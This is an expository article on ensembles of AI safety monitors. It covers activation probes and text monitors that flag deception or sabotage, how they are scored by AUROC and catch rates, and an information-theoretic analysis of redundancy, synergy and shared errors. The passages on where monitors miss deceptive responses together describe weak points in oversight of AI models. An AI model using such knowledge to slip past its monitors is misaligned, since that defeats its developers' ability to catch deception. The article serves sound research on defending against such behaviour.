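# Synergy, redundancy and shared errors in ensembles of AI monitors and probes

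## Probes, monitors and information measured in bits

An ensemble of AI monitors is a group of detectors that score the same language model for the same kind of behaviour, such as deception or help with a cyberattack. Some detectors use the model's input and output text. Others, called probes, use the numbers that the model computes internally. Developers already use both kinds together. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe work at Google DeepMind that led the company to put probes into its Gemini models. They found that a probe paired with a text-reading model worked better than either alone. Developers hope that several imperfect detectors will do better together than the best of them does alone. How well this works depends on how much the detectors' information overlaps and whether they make mistakes on the same cases.

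### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the token's activation at that layer. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used its activations at layer 31, which they chose by cross-validation.

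A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. The label is whatever fact the developer wants to detect, such as whether a response is deceptive or whether a request is harmful. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes for image classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The comparison fits because a probe measures the model without changing it.

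To train one, a developer collects transcripts with known labels, runs the model over them, saves the activations and fits one weight to each number in the vector. The probe's score for a new activation *h* is then

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes that detect sabotage and deception, uses this formula with a fixed rescaling of *h*. Training picks the *w* and *b* that minimise the logistic loss, which is the average of log(1 + e^(−*ys*)) over the training transcripts, with *y* = +1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise. A large score with the right sign costs almost nothing, and a large score with the wrong sign costs a lot. The study fits a separate probe at each of six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model, so one model can supply a small ensemble by itself.

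A conversation has many tokens, each with its own activations, and the developer has to reduce them to one score. The simplest way is to average over tokens. Another is to take the highest token score, which keeps a short harmful passage from being averaged away in a long harmless text. McKenzie and colleagues looked for high-stakes conversations, and the probes that took account of every token did best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole context. Two probes on the same layer can therefore behave quite differently if they combine tokens in different ways.

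### Text monitors, thresholds and AUROC

A text monitor is usually a second language model prompted to look for a particular behaviour. Kramár and colleagues add the user's text to a fixed prompt and treat the model's answer as a yes or a no. McKenzie and colleagues instead calculate a probability from the model's likelihoods for two continuations, one describing the conversation as high-stakes and the other as low-stakes. They also tried fine-tuning the second model on labelled examples. Some text monitors also read the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.

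A text monitor has to process the whole conversation with its own model, while a probe reuses numbers the monitored model has already computed. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a probe therefore needs about a millionth of the compute.

To act on a detector's scores, the developer must set a threshold and flag every case above it. Harmful cases below the threshold are misses, and harmless cases above it are false alarms. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots catches against false alarms. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of medical tests, describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen sick person scores above a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector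 has an AUROC of 1.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch few of its targets when the threshold is set for a false-alarm rate that a developer can tolerate. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps under various pressures, then ran the transcripts through a separate open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to get activations. Their logistic-regression probe for false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979 on transcripts from Gemini agents. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless turns, it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive transcripts. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. There were just 37 deceptive transcripts, so these figures represent 7, 21 and 37 catches and could easily change with another sample. The general pattern is not unique to that test. At a 1% false-alarm rate, McKenzie and colleagues' best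 probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and their best text monitor caught 55%. They concluded that neither was sufficient on its own where false alarms directly affect users.

### Entropy and mutual information

AUROC scores each detector separately, so it doesn't directly measure how much of the information one detector provides is already provided by another. Information theory can measure this overlap directly, and *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann, 2014) sets out the standard definitions.

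Entropy, written H(Y), is the average uncertainty about a label Y. Each possible value with probability *p* contributes *p* × log₂(1/*p*), and the sum is in bits. A yes/no label with even odds has an entropy of exactly one bit, the most that any yes/no label can have. Mutual information, I(Y; S), is the average reduction in that uncertainty once a score S is known:

I(Y; S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S).

Take an invented set of 100 responses, half of them deceptive, and a probe that gives only a yes or a no.

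| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe flags | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Probe does not flag | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Before anyone looks at the probe's output, the uncertainty about deception is 1 bit. After a flag, the probability of deception is 80%, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 0.722 bits. Without a flag, the probability is 20% and the remaining uncertainty is the same. The probe, which is right 80% of the time, therefore supplies 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits, or a little more than a quarter of the original uncertainty.

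The figure depends on how common deception is, so bits measured on a balanced test set do not carry over to real traffic. If only one response in a hundred were deceptive, the label would have just 0.081 bits of entropy, and a probe with the same detection and false alarm rates would supply about 0.012 bits.

Conditional mutual information measures what a second score T adds for someone who has the first:

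I(Y; T | S) = H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, T).

Suppose a text monitor is as accurate as the probe and its errors are independent of the probe's. Of the 50 responses the probe flags, the text monitor flags 32 of the 40 deceptive ones and 2 of the 10 honest ones. Of the other 50, it flags 8 of the 10 deceptive ones and 8 of the 40 honest ones. When the two monitors agree, the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of their verdict, and when they disagree, the odds are even. The average remaining uncertainty falls from 0.722 to 0.539 bits, so the text monitor adds 0.182 bits. A text monitor that copied the probe's verdicts would add no information.

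On its own, this text monitor also provides 0.278 bits. It adds only 0.182 bits once the probe's verdict is known, a sign that the two overlap. The difference of 0.096 bits may not equal the overlap, because some information may be available only from the two scores together. Separating redundant, unique and synergistic information requires a further definition.

### Why a second monitor can help at all

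There is a hard limit on what probes can achieve. The data processing inequality states that no computation on a piece of data can increase the information it holds about something else. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, write it for a model's internal representation R and any function *c* of it:

I(Y; R) ≥ I(Y; *c*(R)).

A probe's score is such a function, and so is a list of ten scores from ten probes, provided that R covers all the activations they use. Adding probes can bring the ensemble closer to the ceiling but cannot raise the ceiling.

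*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard training, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. Billions of comparisons on six language models found no collisions, and the paper's algorithm reconstructs the exact prompt from the activations at one layer. Quantisation, the rounding of a model's numbers to save memory, can break the guarantee. If the text and the activations determine each other, they contain the same information about any label. Strictly speaking, a probe and a text monitor that cover the same text then have the same bits available to them.

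This would make combining detectors look pointless if they could use all the information in their input, but they can't. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in cipher, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but are useless to anyone who cannot decrypt them. The paper therefore fixes the set of predictors that an observer can use, such as all linear classifiers, and counts only the uncertainty that the best predictor in the set can remove. Computation such as decryption can increase usable information in this sense, so the data processing inequality no longer applies to it. Alain and Bengio's experiment on ResNet-50, an image classifier, provides another example. Linear probes got 94% of pictures wrong early in the network and 31% wrong near its end. The later layers cannot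 contain more information about the picture than the earlier ones, but they hold it in a form that a linear classifier can use.

A probe may supply far less information than the activations contain. Pimentel and colleagues show that a probe's average loss gives only a lower bound on the information in the activations, and that the shortfall is exactly the gap between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. A second probe can recover part of that shortfall by using another layer, combining tokens differently, or learning from other examples.

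*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measures how much usable information a second source adds to a first. It trains one classifier on the first source alone and another on both sources together, then subtracts the first classifier's performance from the second's. When performance is measured by log loss, the difference estimates the usable counterpart of conditional mutual information. Comparing separate scores for the two sources can be badly misleading. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it ambiguous. Because few words are ambiguous, this representation would score worse than a dictionary, even though it would supply exactly the information the dictionary lacks. Similarly, a monitor with a mediocre AUROC may improve a good probe more than a second good probe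 would.

A text monitor has a further advantage as a partner, since its language model learned much in training about what fraud or malware looks like, while a probe learns the label only from its labelled examples. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) divide the job of a monitor that reads reasoning into two parts: working out what the model will do, and judging whether that counts as the behaviour in question. They call the shortfall on the first part the information gap and on the second the elicitation error, and they prove that the two together bound how far the monitor falls below an ideal one. They expect elicitation error to dominate for current models, which suggests that text monitors more often misjudge behaviour than misunderstand the reasoning. A probe that learned the label from examples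 might correct some of those misjudgements, though the theory does not guarantee it.

Anwar and colleagues also show that seeing the reasoning as well as the prompt can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2*I), where *I* is the conditional mutual information between reasoning and label given the prompt. The bound is loose when *I* is small. At 0.02 bits, it allows a gain of up to 20 percentage points but does not guarantee one.

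Sometimes a text monitor has new information in the strict sense, because it reads text that the monitored model never processed. For instance, the language model that judged Zhang and colleagues' transcripts also received a record of the same task carried out without the pressure, which a probe on the original run's activations could not have used.

### More information and fewer shared failures

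Two monitors can miss the same deceptive responses and still give a developer much more information together than the better one gives alone, as the invented example shows. With independent errors, the probe and the text monitor each miss 10 of the 50 deceptive responses, but both miss only 2. A different text monitor might flag the same 40 deceptive responses as the probe, along with 10 honest ones that the probe did not flag. Alone, it would provide 0.278 bits, the same as the original text monitor. When combined with the probe, any response that both flag is deceptive and any response that only one flags is honest. Doubt remains only about the 40 responses that neither flags, 10 of which are deceptive. The new monitor therefore adds 0.397 bits to what the probe provides, compared with 0.182 for the original.

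But it also misses all 10 deceptive responses that the probe misses. The whole gain comes from clearing honest responses of suspicion. That helps if false alarms are the problem, but it doesn't help a developer who relies on defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that harm occurs only if all of them fail on the same case.

*Redundancy* has different meanings in engineering and information theory, and the two are easy to confuse. In engineering, redundancy is desirable. Electropedia's *redundancy* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as the "provision of more than one means for performing a function", and adds that engineers can make the extra means deliberately different so that one fault is less likely to disable them all. In information theory, redundancy is the information about the label that either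 of two sources would supply on its own. Two probes with identical scores are completely redundant in this second sense, so the second probe gives no protection against the first one's errors.

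## Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition divides the information that several sources provide about a label according to which sources provide it. Williams and Beer (2010) introduced the method in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* for fields such as neuroscience, where the sources might be the responses of two neurons and the label a stimulus. The same mathematics applies when the sources are the scores of two monitors. With two sources, information can be redundant (either source alone provides it), unique (only one source provides it) or synergistic (only the two together provide it).

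Williams and Beer give a simple example of each kind of information. If one source is a copy of the label and the other is a constant, all the information is unique to the first. If both are copies of the label, all of it is redundant. In their example of pure synergy, the label is the exclusive-or of two yes/no sources, which is yes when they differ and no when they match.

### Exclusive-or

*On the Structure of Information* (Gottwald and Braun, 2024) explains exclusive-or with two fair coins tossed independently. The label records whether the coins show different faces. The four possible outcomes are equally likely.

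| First coin | Second coin | Label: do they differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | No |
| Heads | Tails | Yes |
| Tails | Heads | Yes |
| Tails | Tails | No |

A person who sees only that the first coin landed heads can rule out the last two rows. One of the remaining rows has the label "yes" and the other "no", so the odds are still even. The same is true if the first coin landed tails, or if the person sees only the second coin. If Y is the label, S the first coin and T the second, then I(Y; S) = 0 and I(Y; T) = 0. A person who sees both coins has one row left and knows the label, so I(Y; S, T) = 1 bit, all of which is synergistic.

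*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) compares synergy to an encrypted letter that arrives with a second letter explaining how to decrypt it. A reader with only one letter learns nothing about the message.

### Three equations and four unknowns

Most pairs of sources mix the different kinds of information. If Red is the redundant information, Unq(S) and Unq(T) the unique information in each source, and Syn the synergistic information, the parts must satisfy three equations:

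I(Y; S) = Red + Unq(S)

I(Y; T) = Red + Unq(T)

I(Y; S, T) = Red + Unq(S) + Unq(T) + Syn.

The left-hand sides are ordinary mutual informations, which can be computed from the joint distribution of the label and the sources. The right-hand sides contain four unknowns, too many for three equations to determine. We therefore have to choose a definition for one part, and subtraction then gives the other three.

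Subtracting the first equation from the third gives I(Y; T | S) = Unq(T) + Syn. Conditional mutual information, which measures what a second source adds to a first, therefore does not separate unique from synergistic information.

If no part may be negative, the equations limit redundancy to a range. It cannot exceed the smaller of the two separate mutual informations, because the unique information in the source with the smaller value would then be negative. It also cannot be less than I(Y; S) + I(Y; T) − I(Y; S, T), because synergy would then be negative. In the earlier example, the probe and the text monitor with independent errors each provided 0.278 bits and together provided 0.460. Their redundancy must therefore lie between 0.096 and 0.278 bits, and the equations cannot narrow it further.

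*Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example with one bit of each kind. The label consists of three independent fair bits, A, B and C. A fourth fair bit, Z, is independent of the label. ⊕ denotes exclusive-or.

| Bit of the label | First source contains | Second source contains | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | nothing about A | Unique to the first source |
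| B | B | B | Redundant |
| C | C ⊕ Z | Z | Synergistic |

The third row works like the two letters. C ⊕ Z is C in encrypted form, and Z is the key. If Z is 0, C ⊕ Z equals C, and if Z is 1, it is the opposite of C. Without Z, both possibilities are equally likely, so C ⊕ Z provides no information about C. Someone with both values can recover C by applying exclusive-or again, because (C ⊕ Z) ⊕ Z = C.

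The first source therefore provides 2 bits (A and B), the second provides 1 bit (B), and together they provide all 3. These totals fit the intended solution of Red = 1, Unq(S) = 1, Unq(T) = 0 and Syn = 1, but they also fit Red = 0, Unq(S) = 2, Unq(T) = 1 and Syn = 0. The second solution would be natural for a different pair of sources, where the first contains A and B and the second contains only C. Both pairs have the same three mutual informations, so a definition based on those numbers alone must give both the same decomposition.

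### Why co-information can be zero

Before 2010, researchers usually measured redundancy and synergy together. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) traces this practice to McGill's work in 1954. The measure, co-information, is

I(Y; S) + I(Y; T) − I(Y; S, T) = Red − Syn.

The right-hand side follows from the three equations above for any definition of redundancy. A positive value means that redundancy exceeds synergy, and a negative value means the reverse. In the earlier example, the probe and text monitor appeared to overlap by 0.096 bits. That figure is their co-information, so it is only the amount by which redundancy exceeds synergy.

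For Venkatesh and colleagues' three-bit label, co-information is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, even though the sources have one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy. It is also zero for the other pair, which has neither. Adding ten more shared bits and ten more encrypted bits to the three-bit example would leave its co-information at zero.

Williams and Beer wanted to explain why this kind of measure is sometimes negative, which had puzzled its users because information is normally a non-negative amount. They concluded that the measure confounds synergy with redundancy. Their version, interaction information, has the opposite sign for two sources and is harder to interpret for three. With three sources, it equals +1 bit both when the sources are independent bits and the label is their exclusive-or (pure synergy) and when all three sources are copies of the label (pure redundancy).

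### The MMI rule

The simplest way to fix the fourth unknown is to set redundancy to the highest value that the equations allow:

Red = min{I(Y; S), I(Y; T)}.

The minimum mutual information (MMI) rule, which Venkatesh and colleagues credit to Barrett, makes redundancy as large as possible, and therefore synergy too. Under this rule, the weaker source never has any unique information. Synergy equals the joint gain, which is I(Y; S, T) minus the larger of I(Y; S) and I(Y; T). The joint gain is the information about Y that the two sources together provide beyond the better one alone.

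The rule is easy to apply because it requires only three mutual informations. For the three-bit label, it gives the intended answer of 1 bit of redundancy. But it also gives 1 bit of redundancy when the first source contains A and B and the second contains only C, although those sources have nothing in common. *A Measure of Synergy Based on Union Information* (Gomes and Figueiredo, 2024) objects that measures of this type depend only on the amount of information, not its content.

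### The minimum-synergy decomposition

*Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) starts from the idea that unique information must be useful to someone. Wibral and colleagues describe this as a game in which Alice, who has one source, must prove that it contains information the other source lacks.

Bertschinger and colleagues define unique information using decision problems. An agent sees the value of one source, chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on the action and the true label. For example, an analyst might see a monitor's score and decide whether to block a response, with one penalty for blocking an honest response and another for allowing a deceptive one. A source S has unique information relative to T if, in at least one such problem, the best strategy using S gets a higher average reward than the best strategy using T.

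The agent never sees both sources at once, so the answer depends only on how each source relates to the label. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore require that the amount of unique information also depend only on those two relationships. Let P be the actual joint distribution of Y, S and T. Let Δ be the set of all joint distributions Q that keep each source's relationship to the label, so that Q(Y, S) = P(Y, S) and Q(Y, T) = P(Y, T). Distributions in Δ can differ only in how the two sources vary together once the label is fixed. The definition is

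Unq(S) = min over Q in Δ of I_Q(Y; S | T),

where I_Q is the conditional mutual information calculated under Q.

For every Q in Δ, I_Q(Y; S | T) equals unique information plus synergy. The unique information depends only on the two relationships that stay fixed, so it is the same throughout Δ and only the synergy can vary. Bertschinger and colleagues also assume that at least one distribution in Δ has no synergy. In any such distribution, the conditional mutual information is at its minimum and equals the unique information.

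They defend the assumption by arguing that synergy depends on how all three variables behave together, so nobody should be able to detect it from the two pairs separately. They also prove that any other non-negative, continuous definition that meets their requirement must assign at least as much synergy as theirs. Their definition is therefore called the minimum-synergy decomposition, although many papers call it BROJA, after its authors.

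Exclusive-or is a convenient test. Each coin is independent of the label, so Δ includes a distribution in which the two coins and the label are mutually independent. Under that distribution I_Q(Y; S | T) = 0, so the first coin has no unique information, and by symmetry neither does the second. Redundancy is I(Y; S) − Unq(S) = 0. The entire bit is therefore synergistic, as it should be.

In less symmetrical cases, a computer has to search for the minimum. For a yes/no label and two yes/no sources, the search has only two free parameters, and the problem is convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum.

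#### When a source has no unique information

Bertschinger and colleagues show that Unq(S) is zero exactly when someone could imitate S by adding noise to T. More precisely, there must be a table of probabilities λ(t; s), which gives the chance of outputting *s* after seeing *t* and does not depend on the label, such that

P(Y = y, S = s) = Σ_t P(Y = y, T = t) λ(t; s).

The statistician David Blackwell proved that S can be imitated in this way if and only if T is at least as useful as S in every one of the decision problems. A monitor that repeats another's verdicts but randomly reverses one in ten therefore has no unique information.

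The condition depends on a source's statistics, not its origin. Two monitors that make independent errors at the same rates can each imitate the other perfectly with no added noise, so neither has unique information. In the earlier example, all 0.278 bits that the probe provides therefore count as redundant, and the 0.182 bits that the text monitor adds count as synergy. If the text monitor copied the probe, the redundancy would still be 0.278 bits, but the synergy would be zero. Under this definition, if each monitor's error rates stay the same, changing how often the two err together affects only the synergy.

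The MMI rule and the minimum-synergy decomposition agree whenever one source is a noisier version of the other, because both assign no unique information to the noisier one. They can differ when each source is better for some purpose. Suppose half of all responses are deceptive. One detector flags half of the deceptive responses and no honest ones, while the other flags every deceptive response and half of the honest ones. Each detector provides 0.311 bits about whether a response is deceptive, and together they provide 0.5. The MMI rule counts 0.189 bits as synergy and none as unique, while the minimum-synergy decomposition counts 0.189 bits as unique to each detector and none as synergy.

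#### Additivity

Suppose a label and its two sources each have two components, and the three first components are jointly independent of the three second components. A definition is additive if decomposing each set of components separately and adding the results gives the same answer as decomposing them together. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that their definition is additive.

In the three-bit example, the rows for A, B and C are independent systems, with one bit of unique information, one of redundancy and one of synergy. By additivity, the decomposition of the whole is the sum of their decompositions. The minimum-synergy definition gives this result.

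The MMI rule is not additive. For example, a label might consist of two independent coin flips, with the first source giving the first flip and the second source giving the second. For either flip alone, one source provides 1 bit and the other provides nothing, so the rule gives a redundancy of zero. For both flips together, each source provides 1 bit, so the rule gives a redundancy of 1 bit, although the separate redundancies sum to zero. A review by Liardi and colleagues checked 19 definitions and found that only six, including the minimum-synergy one, are additive.

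### How far the definitions disagree

This two-coin label has been central to the dispute from the start. For each value of the label, Williams and Beer's original definition takes the average reduction in surprise from each source and keeps the smaller of the two. Redundancy is the average of these minimums over all values. For the two-coin label, each source reduces surprise by 1 bit whatever the outcome, so the definition gives 1 bit of redundancy even though the sources are different coins. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that this definition does not fully capture the concept of redundancy and proposed a replacement. Many others followed, and Liardi and colleagues found no consensus on which is best.

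*A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy* (Kolchinsky, 2019) offers one alternative. It defines redundancy as the information in the most informative possible source that is a noisier version of each of the two actual sources.

The following example shows how widely the definitions can differ. A label is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The first source is 1 if the label is 2, the second is 1 if the label is 1, and each is 0 otherwise. Each source provides 0.918 bits about the label, and together they provide all 1.585 bits needed to determine it. Williams and Beer used this distribution as an example, and Gomes and Figueiredo later used it to criticise other definitions.

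| Definition of redundancy | Redundant | Unique to each source | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 0.585 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| MMI rule | 0.918 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Minimum-synergy | 0.252 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Kolchinsky, in the same equations | 0 | 0.918 | −0.252 |

Every row satisfies the three equations. Williams and Beer interpret their 0.585 bits as the information gained when either source narrows the possible labels from three to two. The minimum-synergy definition gives zero synergy because the label determines both sources, so only one joint distribution preserves each source's relationship with the label. Gomes and Figueiredo call the negative synergy in the last row "arguably meaningless".

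They object that the minimum-synergy decomposition ignores how the sources relate to each other. In the coin example, it calculates redundancy from each coin's relationship to the label, and those relationships alone would permit impossible outcomes, such as two heads with the label "yes". According to Liardi and colleagues, other critics say that the definition exaggerates redundancy by artificially increasing the correlation between sources, and that its decision problems are too restrictive because more general games can violate its central requirement. However, it satisfies 16 of the properties that Liardi and colleagues compared, more than any other definition.

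Because of these disagreements, a reported amount of synergy between monitors is hard to interpret unless the definition is stated with it. The separate and joint mutual informations do not depend on the definition, and neither does the amount of information that a second monitor adds to a first.

### Properties that cannot hold together

Some of the disagreement is unavoidable. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that no definition can have all three of the following properties, even with only two sources:

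- No part is ever negative.
- Renaming or reordering the values of a variable does not change the result.
- Redundancy obeys a chain rule. For a label with two components, the redundancy about the whole equals the redundancy about the first component plus the redundancy about the second once the first is known.

Ordinary mutual information has all three. The proof again uses two independent fair coins, S and T. X records whether they differ, and the label is the pair (S, X).

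When S is taken as the first component, the sources have no redundancy about S because the second coin provides no information about the first. Once S is known, the first coin provides no further information, so the sources have no redundancy about X either, and the total redundancy is zero.

If we start with X instead, the redundancy is again zero, because neither coin alone provides any information about X. But once X is known, each coin determines the other, so either one gives the value of S. This adds one bit of redundancy. The total is therefore one bit, although the label is the same pair in a different order.

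Liardi and colleagues independently proved a closely related result: the chain rule conflicts with the basic axioms that Williams and Beer proposed for redundancy.

Another conflict appears with three sources. Many researchers want redundancy to be zero for the two-coin label, where each source is one of two independent coins. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, showed that the minimum-synergy decomposition cannot be extended to more sources within Williams and Beer's framework without producing negative parts. Matthias and colleagues give a version of the argument in which the three sources are the two coins and X, and the label is all three values together. Any two of the values determine the third, so the label contains only 2 bits. Each source provides 1 bit about the label, for a total of 3, so at least two sources must overlap if no part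 is negative. But any two sources are independent of each other and together are equivalent to the label, so by the two-coin requirement they should have no redundancy.

#### What defenders reply

Matthias and colleagues compare their theorem to Arrow's theorem on voting, which shows that no ranked voting system can meet a set of seemingly reasonable conditions. Researchers can use such results to decide which combinations of properties are worth looking for. Matthias and colleagues do not conclude that researchers should abandon the method, and they point to practical successes, such as neural networks whose neurons learn by optimising the parts of a decomposition.

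The most common response is to give up the chain rule. Defenders of the minimum-synergy decomposition can argue that its meaning for decisions is more important than a structural property. Losing the chain rule matters little in the simplest monitoring problem, because a yes/no label can't be split into two informative components. But if the label recorded several kinds of harm at once, the redundancy about all of them would not generally equal the sum of the redundancies found by taking them one at a time.

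Another response is to accept negative parts and interpret them as misinformation. Matthias and colleagues explain how this works when redundancy is defined by what two observers both know. Suppose that both coins land heads and each observer sees one of them. Both observers know that at least one coin landed heads. This rules out only two tails, leaving three equally likely outcomes. If the label is whether the coins differ, the correct answer is "no", which holds in only one of the three outcomes. The shared knowledge lowers the probability of the correct answer from 1/2 to 1/3, so the redundancy is log₂(2/3), or −0.585 bits.

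If the label is instead the pair of coins, the same shared knowledge raises the probability of the right answer from 1/4 to 1/3. The redundancy is then 0.415 bits, even though the coins are independent. Supporters of this definition therefore reject the claim that redundancy must be zero for the two-coin label. Matthias and colleagues think negative parts can be reasonable, but that anyone who proposes them has to explain what those parts mean.

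Kolchinsky questions the equations themselves, which treat information like areas in a Venn diagram, where the size of a union equals the sum of the two sizes minus their overlap. He regards this as an analogy that need not hold, and defines redundancy and union information (what at least one source provides) independently of each other. Synergy is then the joint information minus the union information. For two sources, his union measure agrees with the minimum-synergy decomposition, so the three-valued label above has zero synergy instead of −0.252 bits. However, redundancy, unique information and synergy may no longer add up to the total. Matthias and colleagues object that the result is no longer a decomposition of mutual information, and that parts that do not add up cannot have their usual interpretation.

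Gottwald and Braun argue that amounts of information do not overlap or add up like parts of a whole, and that a source's unique contribution can depend on whether someone observes it first or second.

Researchers who find none of these replies convincing can still use co-information and similar measures, which need no new definition but cannot separate all the parts. For those who want a decomposition, Liardi and colleagues recommend choosing a definition to suit the question. If the parts should represent information that someone can use, they should not be negative. If the data are noisy, the definition should be continuous, so that small errors in the estimated probabilities cause only small changes in the result. For two sources, the MMI rule and the minimum-synergy decomposition meet both conditions.

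### More than two sources

With three sources, new kinds of overlap appear. Some information might be available either from the first source alone or from the second and third together, but not from the second or third alone. Williams and Beer's framework has a separate part for every such possibility. For *n* sources, the number of parts is the *n*th Dedekind number minus two, but there are only 2ⁿ − 1 equations constraining them.

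| Sources | Parts | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
| 6 | 7,828,352 | 63 |

A full decomposition for eight sources has more than 5 × 10²² parts. It is infeasible even for a modest ensemble, such as six probes on different layers of one model.

A researcher can avoid the problem by dividing the ensemble into two groups and treating each group as a single source. Bertschinger and colleagues suggest measuring the unique information in one source relative to all the others together. They prove that this amount can shrink but never grow as sources are added to the comparison group. A probe that has unique information relative to one text monitor may therefore have none after four more monitors are added.

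## When two monitors together know more than the better one

If S is the better of two monitors' scores and T the weaker one, their joint gain is the information that T adds to S. By the three equations of partial information decomposition, it is

I(Y; T | S) = Unq(T) + Syn.

A positive gain does not prove synergy, because it could come from the weaker monitor's unique information instead. A gain of zero rules out both, provided neither can be negative.

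For the earlier pair of detectors that had 0.189 bits of unique information each and no synergy, the whole gain is unique information.

Other pairs of monitors gain from being combined even though neither has unique information. Suppose half of all requests are dangerous, and a model complies with half of the dangerous requests and half of the others. The label is "yes" when the model complies with a dangerous request. One monitor detects dangerous requests perfectly and the other detects compliance perfectly. Each can rule out a "yes" but cannot confirm one, so each alone provides only 0.311 bits about the label. Together they provide 0.811 bits, which is all of the label's uncertainty. Both monitors have the same statistical relationship to the label, so neither has unique information, and the gain of 0.5 bits is entirely synergy. Bertschinger and colleagues report the same figures for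 the logical AND of two coin flips.

### Two scores with correlated errors

Most monitors produce graded scores, and a simple model describes a pair of them with three numbers. Suppose S and T each follow one normal distribution among deceptive responses and another among honest ones, all with a standard deviation of 1. The separation *d*₁ is the distance between S's two means, and *d*₂ is the same distance for T. The error correlation *r* is the correlation between S and T among responses with the same label, which the model assumes is the same for deceptive and honest responses. A score with separation *d*′ has an AUROC of Φ(*d*′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

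Take a probe with *d*₁ = 2 and a text monitor with *d*₂ = 1.5. Their AUROCs are 0.92 and 0.86. The best weighted sum of the two scores has the separation

*d*′² = (*d*₁² + *d*₂² − 2*r* *d*₁ *d*₂) / (1 − *r*²).

The formula is easier to understand if we first subtract from T the part that S predicts, leaving T − *r*S. Among responses with the same label, this remainder has no correlation with S. Its variance is 1 − *r*², and its means are *d*₂ − *r* *d*₁ apart. It is in effect a new score with independent errors, and the squared separations of independent scores add up:

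*d*′² = *d*₁² + (*d*₂ − *r* *d*₁)² / (1 − *r*²).

The two formulas are algebraically equal. The added term in the second one is a square, so a second score can never make the best combination worse. The term is zero only when *r* = *d*₂/*d*₁, which is 0.75 in this example.

| Error correlation | Best weights (S, T) | Best separation | AUROC of best sum | Separation of plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
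| 0 | 1, 0.75 | 2.50 | 0.96 | 2.47 |
| 0.75 | 1, 0 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 1.87 |
| 0.95 | 1, −0.70 | 2.38 | 0.95 | 1.77 |

When the probe's and the text monitor's errors are independent, the second score adds information, and a plain average of the two is almost as good as the best weighting. When the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the text monitor adds nothing to the probe, even though it is a decent detector by itself and disagrees with the probe fairly often.

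At an error correlation of 0.95, combining the monitors helps again, but for a different reason. The two scores rise and fall almost together among responses with the same label, perhaps because both tend to be higher for long responses. A text-monitor score that is high compared with the probe's suggests that this shared noise has pushed both up. The best sum therefore subtracts 70% of the text monitor's score from the probe's, which cancels much of the noise. A plain average adds the noise instead, giving a separation of 1.77, compared with 2 for the probe alone. For these two monitors, averaging beats the probe alone only if the error correlation is below about 0.53. The negative weight is right only while the correlation stays high.

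Negatively correlated errors are better than independent ones. With a correlation of −0.3, one monitor's noise tends to offset the other's, and the best separation is 2.97.

Medical researchers have studied the same problem with diagnostic markers. *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* simulated populations with two predictors whose separations were 0.5 and 1. The AUROC of the combined model was 0.795 when the correlation within each class was −0.1, 0.777 when it was 0.1, and 0.770 when it was 0.2, and the formula gives the same values. In *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points*, a study of tests for slow digestion, simulations indicated that the benefit of combining markers shrinks as their correlation rises, and that little remains at 0.7 and above. This is a good rule for markers of equal quality. If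 both separations are *d*, the formula reduces to *d*′² = 2*d*²/(1 + *r*), which falls as *r* increases. If one marker is clearly weaker, the benefit disappears at a lower correlation and then returns as the correlation rises further.

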